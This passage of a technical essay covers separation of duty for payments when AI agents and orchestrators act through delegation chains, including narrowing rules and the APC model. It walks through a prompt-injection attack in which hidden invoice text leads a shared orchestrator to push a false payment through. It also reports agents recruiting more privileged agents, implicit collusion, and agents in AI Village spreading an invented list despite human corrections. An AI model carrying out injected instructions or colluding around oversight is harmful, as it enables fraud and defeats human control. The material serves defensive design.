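| Two people use one right twice | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

Type-2 is the best default for separation of duty, and the integrity rule is a useful addition because it acts earlier. But each constraint covers only two steps, so neither type can express every policy. A purchasing department that wants at least three people across four steps would have to choose three of the steps and require different people for each pair of them, which is stricter than the original policy.

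### Restricting the person who provides cover

An office that can't change its workflow software can still make delegation safer by limiting what a delegatee may do in the meantime. After his cheque-office simulation, Schaad noted that separation rules could simply take precedence over delegation whenever the two conflict, but he thought that designers should consider other remedies. He suggested five:

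- barring certain roles from delegation, or certain users from delegating
- considering which roles the people involved already hold or have active
- considering what a user has already done in a role
- revoking delegated roles as soon as nobody needs them
- suspending the delegatee's original roles while they cover for a colleague

Under the last of these, Jonathan would have lost his accountant and clerk roles while he covered for Andreas as supervisor, so he could have signed cheques but not prepared or dispatched them. The rule is simple to explain to staff, and it lets people help colleagues whose roles conflict with their own.

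Suspension has the same weakness as simple dynamic separation, though. Paula could prepare payment 417 on Monday, then approve it on Tuesday while covering for Arthur with her Preparer role suspended. To prevent this, the office would have to combine suspension with a record of past actions, as in the third remedy, or give the covering employee only payments that arrive after the cover begins.

Schaad also proposed splitting a role into a job function and an official position. Andreas, for example, has the function of supervisor and the position of Group Manager. He may delegate the function only to someone who already holds the same position. Jonathan, a Team Manager, can't receive it. This keeps signing rights among senior staff without a separate rule for each pair of roles. But Andreas is the only Group Manager in the example, so nobody could cover for him.

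His later thesis loosens this restriction in a case study of a bank branch. One version lets people delegate only to colleagues in the same or a lower position. Schaad also mentions the opposite rule, allowing delegation only upwards. That would be safer for the right to approve payments than allowing delegation to junior staff, but it would give senior managers more work. Neither rule replaces a constraint on the payment itself, because a senior colleague may have prepared it.

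### Delegations that leave a task unfinished

Each of these restrictions, like a transfer, can leave too few people to finish a task. Crampton and Khambhammettu (2008), in *Delegation and Satisfiability in Workflow Systems*, studied which delegations can make a workflow impossible to complete. A grant can't do this, because everyone keeps their existing rights, so any assignment of people to steps that worked before still works. The system should test a transfer before allowing it, because a transfer can make the workflow impossible to complete.

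The test has to cover work in progress as well as future tasks. In an example adapted from Crampton and Khambhammettu, three different people must perform the three steps of a payment. The system has already assigned the first step of one payment to Ana and the second to Cal. Ben then transfers to Ana his right to release payments.

| Step | Authorised before the transfer | Authorised after the transfer | Payment in progress |
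|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Approve | Ana, Cal | Ana, Cal | Cal |
| Release | Ben, Cal | Ana, Cal | Nobody |

The office can still complete new payments, because Ben can prepare them, Ana can approve them and Cal can release them. But the payment in progress is stuck. Ben could have released it before the transfer, but now only Ana and Cal can, and each already has another step in it. A system that checked only whether new payments can be completed would allow the transfer and leave this payment stuck.

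The check also depends on how the system distributes work. Some workflow systems assign steps to people, who must perform them. If Ben transfers a right, such a system has to determine whether the steps already on his list also go to the delegatee. If they do, it must check that the revised lists still satisfy every constraint. In other systems, people ask to perform available steps, and the system should refuse any request that would make the remaining steps impossible to complete.

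Grants are no longer harmless if the office adopts Schaad's suspension rule. A grant to Paula that suspends her Preparer role takes a right out of use, just as a transfer does, and if she is the only Preparer, nobody can prepare new payments. The office should therefore run the same test on any grant that comes with a suspension. Crampton and Khambhammettu left the effect of revocation to future work, but revoking a right from the only person who can still perform a step could also make a task impossible to finish.

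The choice of delegatee can also depend on who has already worked on a task. In an example from Wang's thesis, Alice, the only person who can perform a task's second step, needs someone to cover for her. The task's Type-2 constraint accepts Dave as a partner for Bob and Elaine as a partner for Carl, so Alice should delegate to Dave if Bob performed the first step and to Elaine if Carl did. A system could help by showing delegators which colleagues could finish their pending tasks. For unexpected absences, Wang suggests preparing default delegation plans in advance.

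### The missing people in a longer chain

The security proof relies on the model's ban on onward delegation, which guarantees that every source held the role before anyone delegated. The ban also means that naming the performer and the source identifies everyone involved in a step.

Checking only the performer and source of each step can miss a conflict when the delegation chain is longer. Suppose Nadia prepares payment 417 with her own right, receives the Approver role from Arthur and delegates it to Tom, who approves the payment. Nadia is both performer and source of the first step, Tom is the performer of the second, and Arthur is the source of the second. All four pairings across the two steps contain different people, so even a Type-2 constraint allows the approval, although Nadia chose the person who approved her own payment.

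## Deciding whose identity counts when agents and sub-agents act

AI agents routinely create chains like the one that let Tom approve Nadia's payment. Suppose Alice, a Treasurer, tells an orchestrator to prepare a payment, and the orchestrator gives the job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent is the performer, Alice is the source, and the orchestrator is neither. But the payment system can compare only the identities it receives, which depend on how the agent signs in.

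### Three ways an agent can appear to a service

The simplest way for an agent to act for Alice is to sign in as her, using her password or a copy of her access token. This is called *impersonation*. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often log such an agent's actions exactly as if the user had performed them. Agents that operate a web browser tend to work this way because they click through the same pages as a person. Even if an office plans to use a better method, impersonation occurs as soon as Alice lets an agent use a browser in which she is logged in.

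The agent can instead act as itself *on behalf of* Alice, so that each request carries both identities. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a service should then be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. In the paper's design, Alice logs in to an identity provider (a service that vouches for users), registers the agent there, and signs a credential that links the agent to her.

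Finally, the agent can have its own account, as a backup program might. South expects the most likely choice for businesses in the near term to be an enhanced version, which adds details such as the agent's model and version. But an independent account doesn't show who asked for the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of a worse case, in which several people share the account or nobody is linked to it.

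If Alice's agent prepares a payment, the system records the following:

| How the agent signs in | Recorded performer | Recorded source | What a check can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Alice | Alice | Alice | People |
| As itself, on Alice's behalf | The agent | Alice | People and agents |
| With its own account | The agent | The agent | Agents |

A designer who chooses a Type-2 constraint can therefore get a weaker one. Type-2 compares both the performer and the source of one step with both the performer and the source of the other, making four comparisons. Under impersonation, the recorded performer is always the source, so these comparisons are equivalent to Type-1, which compares only sources. With independent accounts, they are equivalent to comparing only performers.

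When an agent has its own account, its user can easily get around separation of duty. Suppose Alice's agent prepares a payment under its own account and Alice then approves it herself. Every check passes because the preparer and the approver have different names. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, requires the person or agent that publishes a document to be different from its author. It enforces this at the interface that changes the document's status, so a faulty or modified app cannot skip the rule. But a rule of this form would still let Alice publish what her agent wrote under its own name, even though it would stop her from publishing what she wrote herself.

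Mixing the options also causes trouble. Suppose one agent prepares a payment while signed in as Alice, then approves it on Bob's behalf. The record for the first step contains only Alice, and the record for the second contains the agent and Bob. The names differ in all four Type-2 comparisons, although the same agent did both steps. The office should require agents to act on somebody's behalf at every step of a sensitive task. South points out that one agent may alternate between working independently and working for a user, so it makes sense to attach this requirement to the step, whichever agent performs it.

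### What the type of delegation changes

*Overlaying Governance* requires agents to have identities distinct from those of users and to act only under a user's delegation. It describes six types of delegation:

- *full*, in which the agent acts for the delegator without restrictions
- *scoped*, which covers only some actions or resources
- *conditional*, which applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network
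- *depth-bounded*, which limits how many times agents can pass the authority on
- *temporal*, which expires
- *group*, which needs the agreement of several people

Most of these limit what the agent can do, or when, and don't affect whose names the check should compare. Full and group delegation, however, need more care.

Full delegation is different from classical impersonation, although the paper equates them. An agent has full delegation when it holds all of Alice's rights, but it impersonates her only if nobody can tell that the agent is the one using them. An agent with full delegation could still sign each request with its own name as well as hers, and an office that allows full delegation should require this.

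Group delegation gives a step more than one source. If Alice and Bob must both agree before an agent can prepare payments, both are sources of the preparation and neither should approve the result, which could leave a small office without an approver.

A separation-of-duty check also depends on which delegation an agent is using. The permission check in *Overlaying Governance* tests only whether a delegation from any permitted user reaches the agent. If Alice and Bob have both delegated to the agent, it passes whichever delegation is in use, so the result doesn't identify the user whose identity should count for separation of duty. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents that several users share.

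Wang's workflow system makes users name the source of the right they are using, but an agent may get this wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites tests in which language models summarised meetings for several parties and leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. A model that loses track of whose information it is handling might also lose track of whose right it is using. The software around the agent should therefore fill in the source from the request that started the task.

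### Four arrangements for one payment

Suppose Bob has now become a Treasurer too. Either he or Alice may prepare or approve a payment, but two different Treasurers must do the two steps. All agents sign in as themselves on somebody's behalf, and the system records the original holder of the right as the source. Alice and Bob could organise the work in four ways:

- *A:* Alice uses two agents, one to prepare the payment and one to approve it.
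- *B:* Alice delegates the preparation and Bob delegates the approval, both to the same agent.
- *C:* Alice and Bob each delegate one step to the same orchestrator, which gives the steps to two different sub-agents.
- *D:* Alice and Bob use separate agents that have the same operator, model or instructions.

The last column of the table gives the result of comparing every member of one chain with every member of the other.

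| | Chain for preparing | Chain for approving | Performers only | Type-1 | Type-2 | Full chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alice, Agent 1 | Alice, Agent 2 | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| B | Alice, Agent 1 | Bob, Agent 1 | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| C | Alice, orchestrator, Sub-agent 1 | Bob, orchestrator, Sub-agent 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
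| D | Alice, Agent 1 | Bob, Agent 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In A, Alice does everything herself, using two agents as tools. The second agent may catch the first one's mistakes, but it won't stop her from stealing, because she instructs both. An ordinary workflow system that treats each agent as a separate user would allow the payment.

B resembles the bank task in which Bob used Alice's right for one step and his own for the other. Two people have contributed rights, which satisfies Type-1, but only one agent has handled the payment. If that agent misreads the invoice when preparing the payment, it may well misread it again when approving the payment.

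The published checks miss arrangement C. The sub-agents differ, the sources differ, and neither sub-agent is a person, but the orchestrator has received both rights and writes the instructions for both steps. This case is realistic, since a company might well buy one orchestrator and let all its staff use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that delegation among agents can branch and merge. Here the chains from Alice and Bob merge at the orchestrator and then separate again, so their ends look independent.

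### Comparing every member of both chains

Comparing full chains is an extension of Type-2 proposed here. Let the chain for one step be X = ⟨x₀, x₁, …, xₘ⟩ and the chain for the other be Y = ⟨y₀, y₁, …, yₙ⟩. The system allows the later step only if

xᵢ ≠ yⱼ for every i from 0 to m and every j from 0 to n

This takes (m + 1) × (n + 1) comparisons. In C, each chain has three members, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs:

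| | Bob | Orchestrator | Sub-agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Different | Different | Different |
| **Orchestrator** | Different | Same | Different |
| **Sub-agent 1** | Different | Different | Different |

Type-2 makes only the four comparisons in the corners of this table, so it misses the match in the centre. The two methods are identical when neither chain has more than two members, because neither chain then has anyone in the middle.

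The rule also catches Nadia, because she is the only member of the chain for preparing her payment and the middle member of the chain for approving it. The system can check for a name that appears in both chains, which takes almost no time.

The security proof for source-based enforcement should carry over to longer chains, because the full-chain rule still requires the sources to be different. However, the source must be the original holder. Wang and colleagues could treat the source and the immediate delegator as the same person because their model has no onward delegation. An implementer who copies their design might record only the immediate delegator. If Alice then used two orchestrators, each with its own sub-agent, the system would compare the orchestrators and the sub-agents without any record of Alice.

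A trusted component also has to keep the chain, because a compromised orchestrator that reported its own chain could leave itself out. In *Bounded Agents*, the infrastructure maintains the chain, signs it at creation and consults it before every action. But that chain belongs to one session, and Alice and Bob will usually start their steps in different sessions. The payment system therefore has to store the preparation step's chain with the payment, so that the chain is available when somebody asks to approve the payment.

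This is feasible inside one company but much harder across several. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a multi-step chain verify the chain back to the person who started it. If Bob's agent belongs to an outside supplier, the office may have only the supplier's account of which sub-agents the agent used.

The rule will also block legitimate work. A company with a single orchestrator could not use it for both steps of any payment. The company could set up a second orchestrator for approvals, or Bob could approve payments himself, so that his chain contains only his name.

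Even then, the orchestrator may influence both steps. Suppose Bob asks it to summarise the invoice and approves the payment based on that summary. The orchestrator has not used any of Bob's rights, so it doesn't appear in his chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* keeps separate records of who passed authority to whom and where information came from. The full-chain comparison uses only the authority record, so it misses this influence. Bob has to read the invoice himself, or at least get his summary from a source other than the orchestrator.

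### When separate agents have something in common

All four checks allow D because no name appears twice. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the two agents share and what the office counts as "the same agent". *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, has separate terms for the organisation that provides an agent, the model it uses, and a particular running instance.

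Whether the system compares running instances or registered agents can change its decision. Suppose Alice and Bob each start their own copy of the company's orchestrator. If the system compares running instances, it counts two orchestrators and allows the payment, as in D, but if it compares registered agents, it counts only one and refuses the payment, as in C.

| What the system compares | What a match reveals | Drawback |
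|---|---|---|
| Running instance | One running copy handled both steps | A restart may give the agent a new identifier |
| Registered agent | Both steps used the same configuration | A company with one orchestrator cannot use it for both steps |
| Owner | One person can change both agents | The office needs an up-to-date record of owners |
| Model | Both agents may make the same mistakes | Different models can also make the same mistakes |

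For payments, it seems best to compare registered agents and their owners. Instance identifiers are still useful for reconstructing what happened, but an agent with persistent memory can carry a false belief from one instance to the next, so two instances may not check each other independently.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking each agent to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The system could add that owner to the agent's chain. If Omar in the IT department can rewrite the instructions of both Alice's agent and Bob's agent, his name would then appear in both chains and the system would refuse the payment. Adding the operator, the organisation that configures an agent and supplies its credentials, would go too far because any two agents run by the same company would match.

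Separation of duty is harder to judge when two agents share a model. Zhou and Zhang point out that tasks running on one model can have different identities and permissions, so comparing names doesn't reveal that the model is shared. The two agents may both fail on the same payment. Suppose the preparing agent makes an error in 20 of every 1,000 payments. If the approving agent misses one error in ten, two bad payments get through. If it tends to overlook the same errors as the preparing agent and misses half of them, ten get through.

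Using a different model for approval should help, but less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The same report describes an incident from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. An agent running Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not stop the error from spreading.

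A practical rule would let two agents that use the same model handle small, routine bills and require a person to approve anything larger. Refusing every payment handled by such a pair would be excessive.

### What happens to the collusion assumption

Separation of duty relies on fraud needing a conspiracy between people. With agents, it may not need one. In C, a single compromised orchestrator can direct both steps while Alice and Bob remain honest. An attacker could do it with *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads:

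1. The attacker sends an invoice with hidden text that gives a false account number for a real supplier.
2. Alice asks the orchestrator to prepare the payment. It reads the invoice and tells Sub-agent 1 to enter the false number.
3. Bob asks the orchestrator to check and approve the payment. It reads the invoice again and tells Sub-agent 2 that the supplier has confirmed the new account.
4. Sub-agent 2 approves the payment.

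Sub-agent 2 might refuse an instruction that looked fraudulent, but the orchestrator decides what to tell it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers generally don't train language models to question the authority behind an instruction.

Wang and colleagues' definition would not flag this, because Alice and Bob could have made the payment together without delegating. Counting the fewest participants works better, provided the auditor includes agents and counts how many parties would have to be dishonest or compromised for a false payment to go through. That number is one in A (Alice), B (the shared agent) and C (the orchestrator). In D it is two agents, unless one trick works on both or one person can rewrite both sets of instructions.

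An agent can also get around its own limits by asking another agent for help. In 2025 the security company AppOmni found that ServiceNow's default settings could allow a low-privileged agent to recruit a more privileged one, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry analysis that says humans cannot approve their own requests but agents can, by routing them through each other. The paper tests its own design with one agent that is hostile or under an attacker's control, and leaves collusion between agents out of scope.

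Blocking messages between the preparing and approving agents would make this harder, but agents can sometimes coordinate without messages. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information, from implicit collusion, in which they arrive at the same strategy without communicating. It cites experiments in which agents playing competing firms divided up a market without being told to. Because these were market games, they provide little evidence of how often agents would cooperate on a false payment, but they do show that an empty message log is weak evidence that two agents acted independently.

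The surest remedy for C is to have Bob approve payments himself instead of leaving that decision to the orchestrator. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends an approval request to the user's own device while the agent waits or does other work. Bob could use it to confirm payments on his phone. The standard lets an agent supply a message explaining the request, which a compromised orchestrator could use to mislead him. The payment system should therefore show him the payee, amount and account number from its own records, and flag the change of account number. The office should reserve these requests for large or unusual payments, so that Bob keeps reading them.

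### Why separate agents with separate owners still help

Dividing a task between agents can still help prevent fraud when different people control them. Suppose Alice owns the preparing agent and Bob owns the approving agent, and each controls only their own agent's instructions and credentials. Someone who steals the credentials of Alice's agent can prepare false payments but cannot approve them. Alice cannot rewrite the instructions of Bob's agent, so to steal she must persuade Bob or deceive his agent. She might succeed, but it is harder than instructing two agents of her own.

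This holds even if both agents run on the same model. In the earlier calculation, an approving agent with the same blind spots still caught 10 of the 20 errors. The two agents also have different instructions, so a hidden message that fools one may not fool the other. AppOmni itself recommends isolating agents' duties and supervising their actions. Its finding therefore supports separating agents more thoroughly.

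The second agent's value as a check depends largely on what it reads. If Bob's agent receives the finished payment with a paragraph from Alice's agent explaining why the payment is correct, it may accept that explanation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites evidence that language models drift towards the apparent view of other agents, and recommends that each agent give its own answer before it sees the others'. It also recommends that agents pass information in fixed fields instead of free text.

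In the payment office, Bob's agent could look up the supplier's account number in the company's own records and work out the amount from the purchase order and the delivery note. Only then would it receive the payment details, as a supplier number, an amount and an account number. An attacker who hid instructions in the invoice could not directly reach Bob's agent, because it would never read the invoice.

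## Narrowing authority at each step of the chain, and what narrowing misses

Comparing two chains shows who took part in a payment, but it doesn't limit what each agent can do. If Alice's preparing agent can also change suppliers' bank details, an attacker who takes over the agent can change them too. Most designs for AI agents published in 2026 address this with narrowing, the rule that a delegatee receives no more authority than its delegator holds. Narrowing limits the damage a compromised agent can do, but it does not preserve separation of duty.

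### The rule and what it guarantees

Let K₀ be the permissions of the person who starts a chain, and Kᵢ the permissions that the i-th party after that person receives. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, states the rule as

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ for every i from 0 to n − 1

and defines the authority that the last agent can actually use as

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

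If every delegation obeys the rule, K* is the same as Kₙ. But if a faulty component gives a sub-agent a permission that its orchestrator never had, the intersection removes that permission. Tallam also removes expired permissions before calculating K*.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) shows by induction that the rule extends to chains of any length. The orchestrator has a subset of Alice's permissions and its sub-agent has a subset of the orchestrator's, so the sub-agent also has a subset of Alice's.

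Suppose Alice can read invoices, prepare payments, approve payments and change bank details. She delegates the first two rights to an orchestrator, which delegates only the right to prepare payments to Sub-agent 1. An attacker who takes over Sub-agent 1 can prepare false payments but cannot approve them or change bank details. Taking over the orchestrator would add only the right to read invoices.

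Several designs apply the same rule to more than permissions. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, it also limits the records an agent can reach. *DelegateGuard* also applies it to the purpose of the work and the places where an agent can send its output. If an orchestrator may send results only to the user and to internal systems, it cannot create a formatting agent that posts them to an outside web address. By contrast, Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, let each new grant add obligations, such as a review before release, but not drop any of its parent's.

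To enforce the rule, a system must be able to determine whether one permission is narrower than another. "Approve payments under $500" and "approve payments to Supplier 12" overlap, but neither contains the other. An agent limited by both may approve only payments under $500 to Supplier 12. *Overlaying Governance* leaves each field of use to solve the general problem of ordering permissions. Wei and Xiong warn that a credential must carry the actual limits and not just the name of a scope. If the office has one scope called "payments", an orchestrator can pass it to a sub-agent unchanged. This satisfies the rule but lets the sub-agent both prepare and approve payments.

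*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing authority at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus. There is little dispute about the mathematics, but it is hard to describe a task precisely enough for software to compare permissions and clearly enough for the user to understand them.

### Why narrowing does not imply separation of duty

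Narrowing compares neighbours in one chain, whereas separation of duty compares two steps, which may belong to different chains. The shared orchestrator shows the difference. Suppose Paula, a Preparer, and Arthur, an Approver, both use it:

| | Person's permissions | Orchestrator receives | Sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula's chain | {prepare} | {prepare} | {prepare} |
| Arthur's chain | {approve} | {approve} | {approve} |

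Each set is a subset of the one before it, so both chains obey the rule. But the orchestrator now holds

{prepare} ∪ {approve} = {prepare, approve}

which is more than either Paula or Arthur holds. If a human employee held both permissions, the office would call it a breach of static separation.

Narrowing keeps the orchestrator's total authority within the combined authority of everyone who delegated to it, but that total can still exceed any one person's authority. Wei and Xiong's theorem has the same limitation. It shows that no delegation can exceed the original grant at the root of its chain, but this payment has two original grants.

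Narrowing further does not solve the problem. If the system limited the orchestrator to the permissions common to both chains, the orchestrator could do nothing, because {prepare} ∩ {approve} is empty. If the system kept the two grants separate, each action would fall within one of them, but the orchestrator would still direct both steps. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires an agent to get a new grant from an independent authority when it needs more authority. This rule is sensible, but an orchestrator could use it to collect the second right.

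The problem can arise within one chain too. As a Treasurer, Alice may prepare some payments and approve others. If she delegates both rights to one agent, K₁ = K₀, so the rule holds. But whether the agent may approve payment 417 depends on who prepared it, which a set of permissions doesn't record.

Conversely, a system can preserve separation of duty while breaking the narrowing rule. For example, an orchestrator limited to this month's invoices might let its sub-agent read invoices from every month, while Arthur still approves every payment himself. Neither property implies the other, so a designer has to check both.

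Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a more general version of this result. Two agents may be able to reach a forbidden outcome by combining their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone. In the smallest example, the outcome requires two capabilities and each agent has one. Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is old in logic and security. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are common, though the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

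An auditor could use Spera's approach by listing the dangerous combinations of permissions, such as {prepare, approve}, and looking for them in each party's total permissions across all chains. The auditor should check Paula and Arthur separately, because the office wants the two of them together to be able to pay suppliers.

Measurements of real products also show that narrowing authority does not ensure separation of duty. Chen and colleagues scored participants in coding-agent systems on 599 possible outcomes. A participant earned 1 for an outcome it could bring about alone, ½ if it needed one other participant, and so on. When OpenAI's Codex ran in the mode that asks the user for approval, the main assistant and the assistants it created had the same average score, 0.764. The new assistants had no more authority than the main assistant, but they added no separation.

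In Google's Gemini CLI, requiring a second model to review actions raised the average number of participants needed from 1.857 to 2.837 in the default mode. This count includes models as participants, so an office that requires two people could not rely on it.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

Xabier Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* adds rules about combinations of actions to ordinary narrowing. In its model, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), each party has a scope with four parts:

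- R, the resources it may use
- A, the types of action it may take
- D, the classes of data it may handle
- X, the pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session

At each delegation, software outside the language model combines the delegator's scope with the scope set for the delegatee's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts can only shrink or stay the same, while the list of prohibited pairs can only grow or stay the same. Suppose the payment office prohibits the pair {prepare, approve} in Alice's scope:

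| Part of the scope | Alice | Orchestrator's role | What the orchestrator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, payments, bank details | Invoices, payments, calendar | Invoices, payments |
| Action types | Read, prepare, approve | Read, prepare, approve, email | Read, prepare, approve |
| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Prohibited pairs | {prepare, approve} | {read, email} | {prepare, approve}, {read, email} |

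The orchestrator receives both payment rights but cannot use both in the same session. When Sub-agent 1 prepares a payment, the system adds "prepare" to the session's history. If any agent in that session then asks to approve a payment, the system finds the prohibited pair and refuses. The second pair has no effect here because the orchestrator can't send email.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this model. The first, *blast radius monotonicity*, says that the set of resources a party can affect never grows from one party to the next. Each resource r has a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each party has a damage budget. A party can use r only if it is in scope and

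blast(r) ≤ budget ceiling − budget already used

By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each delegation. If Alice's ceiling is 1.0, the orchestrator's is 0.7 and its sub-agent's is 0.49. Neither agent can access a customer's personal record, which scores 0.72 in the paper's example. The sub-agent can use a shared team document, which scores 0.40, as long as the chain has used no more than 0.09 of its budget.

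The proof assumes that scopes narrow at each delegation, that each party inherits the amount its parent has already used, and that damage scores are the same throughout the chain. The theorem does not require the set of things an agent can affect to shrink, so a sub-agent may be able to affect everything its orchestrator can.

The second theorem, *composition soundness*, says that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. If an outcome needs two types of action and that pair is in X, the system will refuse whichever comes second. This depends on three assumptions:

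1. Every prohibited outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and X includes such a pair for each outcome.
2. The system decides requests one at a time. Otherwise two sub-agents could ask simultaneously, and each check would miss the other's action.
3. The list of prohibited pairs stays the same throughout the session.

Some attacks need three or more actions and contain no prohibited pair. An agent might read a confidential file, copy its contents into another document, and send that document to a colleague. To block such attacks, the model can also prohibit ordered sequences of actions.

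However, the user declares what a session is for when it starts, and a declaration that explicitly authorises both actions in a prohibited pair can remove that pair from the list. If Alice declares that the session is for preparing and approving payments, she could remove the rule that should stop her from doing both. The theorem then holds only for the shorter list. Declarations cannot override ordered sequences, so the office would do better to prohibit "prepare, then approve" as a sequence. Muruaga uses sequences for longer attacks, but the proof also works for two actions.

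### How far the session history reaches

The history covers the whole session, including actions by other agents earlier in the chain, so Alice can't get round the rule by using two sub-agents, though she can by starting a second session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed it. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation and leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

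The history also records types of action without regard to which payment they concern. As a result, APC is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others:

| Situation | APC's decision | What the office wants |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's two sub-agents prepare and approve payment 417 in one session | Refuse | Refuse |
| Alice's agent prepares payment 417, then approves payment 416, which Carol prepared | Refuse | Allow |
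| Alice's agents prepare payment 417 in one session and approve it in another | Allow | Refuse |
| Alice declares both tasks at the start, which removes the prohibited pair | Allow | Refuse |
| Alice and Bob use the same orchestrator in separate sessions, one to prepare and one to approve payment 417 | Allow | Refuse |

Making sessions longer would catch more violations but also block more honest work like that in the second row. Comparing the full chains stored with each payment avoids both problems, and APC can still limit what agents do within a session.

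### Test results

Muruaga tested APC on 3,154 instances, including 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. These scenarios covered attempts to gain authority, exceed budgets and combine actions across agents. APC gave the expected answer in all 99.

Most of the other tests used injected attacks from three public benchmarks, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates an agent that the attacker already controls, so the result doesn't depend on whether the injection would have worked on the model.

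| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB: disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| ASB: stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The results are strong for attacks that need a prohibited combination, but only if the list is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

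The direct-harm attacks that succeeded used a single permitted action with harmful details. A payment with a false account number is the same kind of attack, because Sub-agent 1 has permission to prepare payments and APC does not check whether the account number is right. A second person is supposed to catch this kind of error or fraud.

APC also made agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an injected attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving approval. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% when those actions were refused and to 58.8% with simulated approval.

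Progent, another permission system for agents, also stopped every attack in a direct comparison on AgentDojo, and its agents completed slightly more tasks. The AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence that tracking a delegation chain helps. The 99 scenarios test the chain more directly, but Muruaga designed them. More importantly for the payment office, these tests cover injected attacks and excessive authority, and don't measure whether two people's duties stay separate.

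### Checking authority again at each action

An agent may act long after it receives its authority, and circumstances can change in between. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, delay, retry or change of context. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, describes the difference with two sets. D is the most that an agent may do through a particular chain, and E(t, c) is what it may do at time t in context c:

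E(t, c) ⊆ D

A valid credential establishes D, but E may have become smaller since the agent received it. For separation of duty, the later check must also take account of what people have done in the meantime. For example:

| Time | Event | Is there a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Bob delegates to Agent 2 the right to approve payment 417, which Alice prepared | No |
| 9:20 | Bob corrects the payment's account number himself | Bob has now helped prepare the payment |
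| 9:30 | Agent 2 asks to approve the payment on Bob's behalf | Yes, because Bob is in both chains |

A check at 9:00 would miss the conflict, and so would a check at 9:30 that tested only whether Agent 2 still had the right to approve, because it does. The shared orchestrator would always pass that test for the same reason. The payment system also has to compare the chains again and count Bob's correction as part of the preparation.

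Checking each action also helps with the *confused deputy* problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission persuades another agent that has it to act. Tallam argues that narrowing rules this out, because the second agent's authority cannot exceed the intersection along the chain. But that works only if the system treats the request as a continuation of the first agent's chain.

Suppose Sub-agent 1, which can only prepare payments, asks Bob's agent to approve one. If the system adds Bob's agent to the end of Alice's chain, the intersection of {prepare} and {approve} is empty, so the system refuses. If Bob's agent instead treats the request as ordinary information and uses the right it received from Bob, the chain from Bob is valid and the system allows the approval. To prevent this, the system must check whether Bob authorised this particular approval.

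Software can run these checks often. APC's full check took a median of 0.05 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, excluding network delays and the model's running time. People cannot approve requests that quickly, and may give broad, lasting approvals to avoid being asked again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore suggests narrow credentials and logging for low-risk reading, a check by the receiving service for medium-risk actions, and fresh human approval for high-risk actions, including payments.

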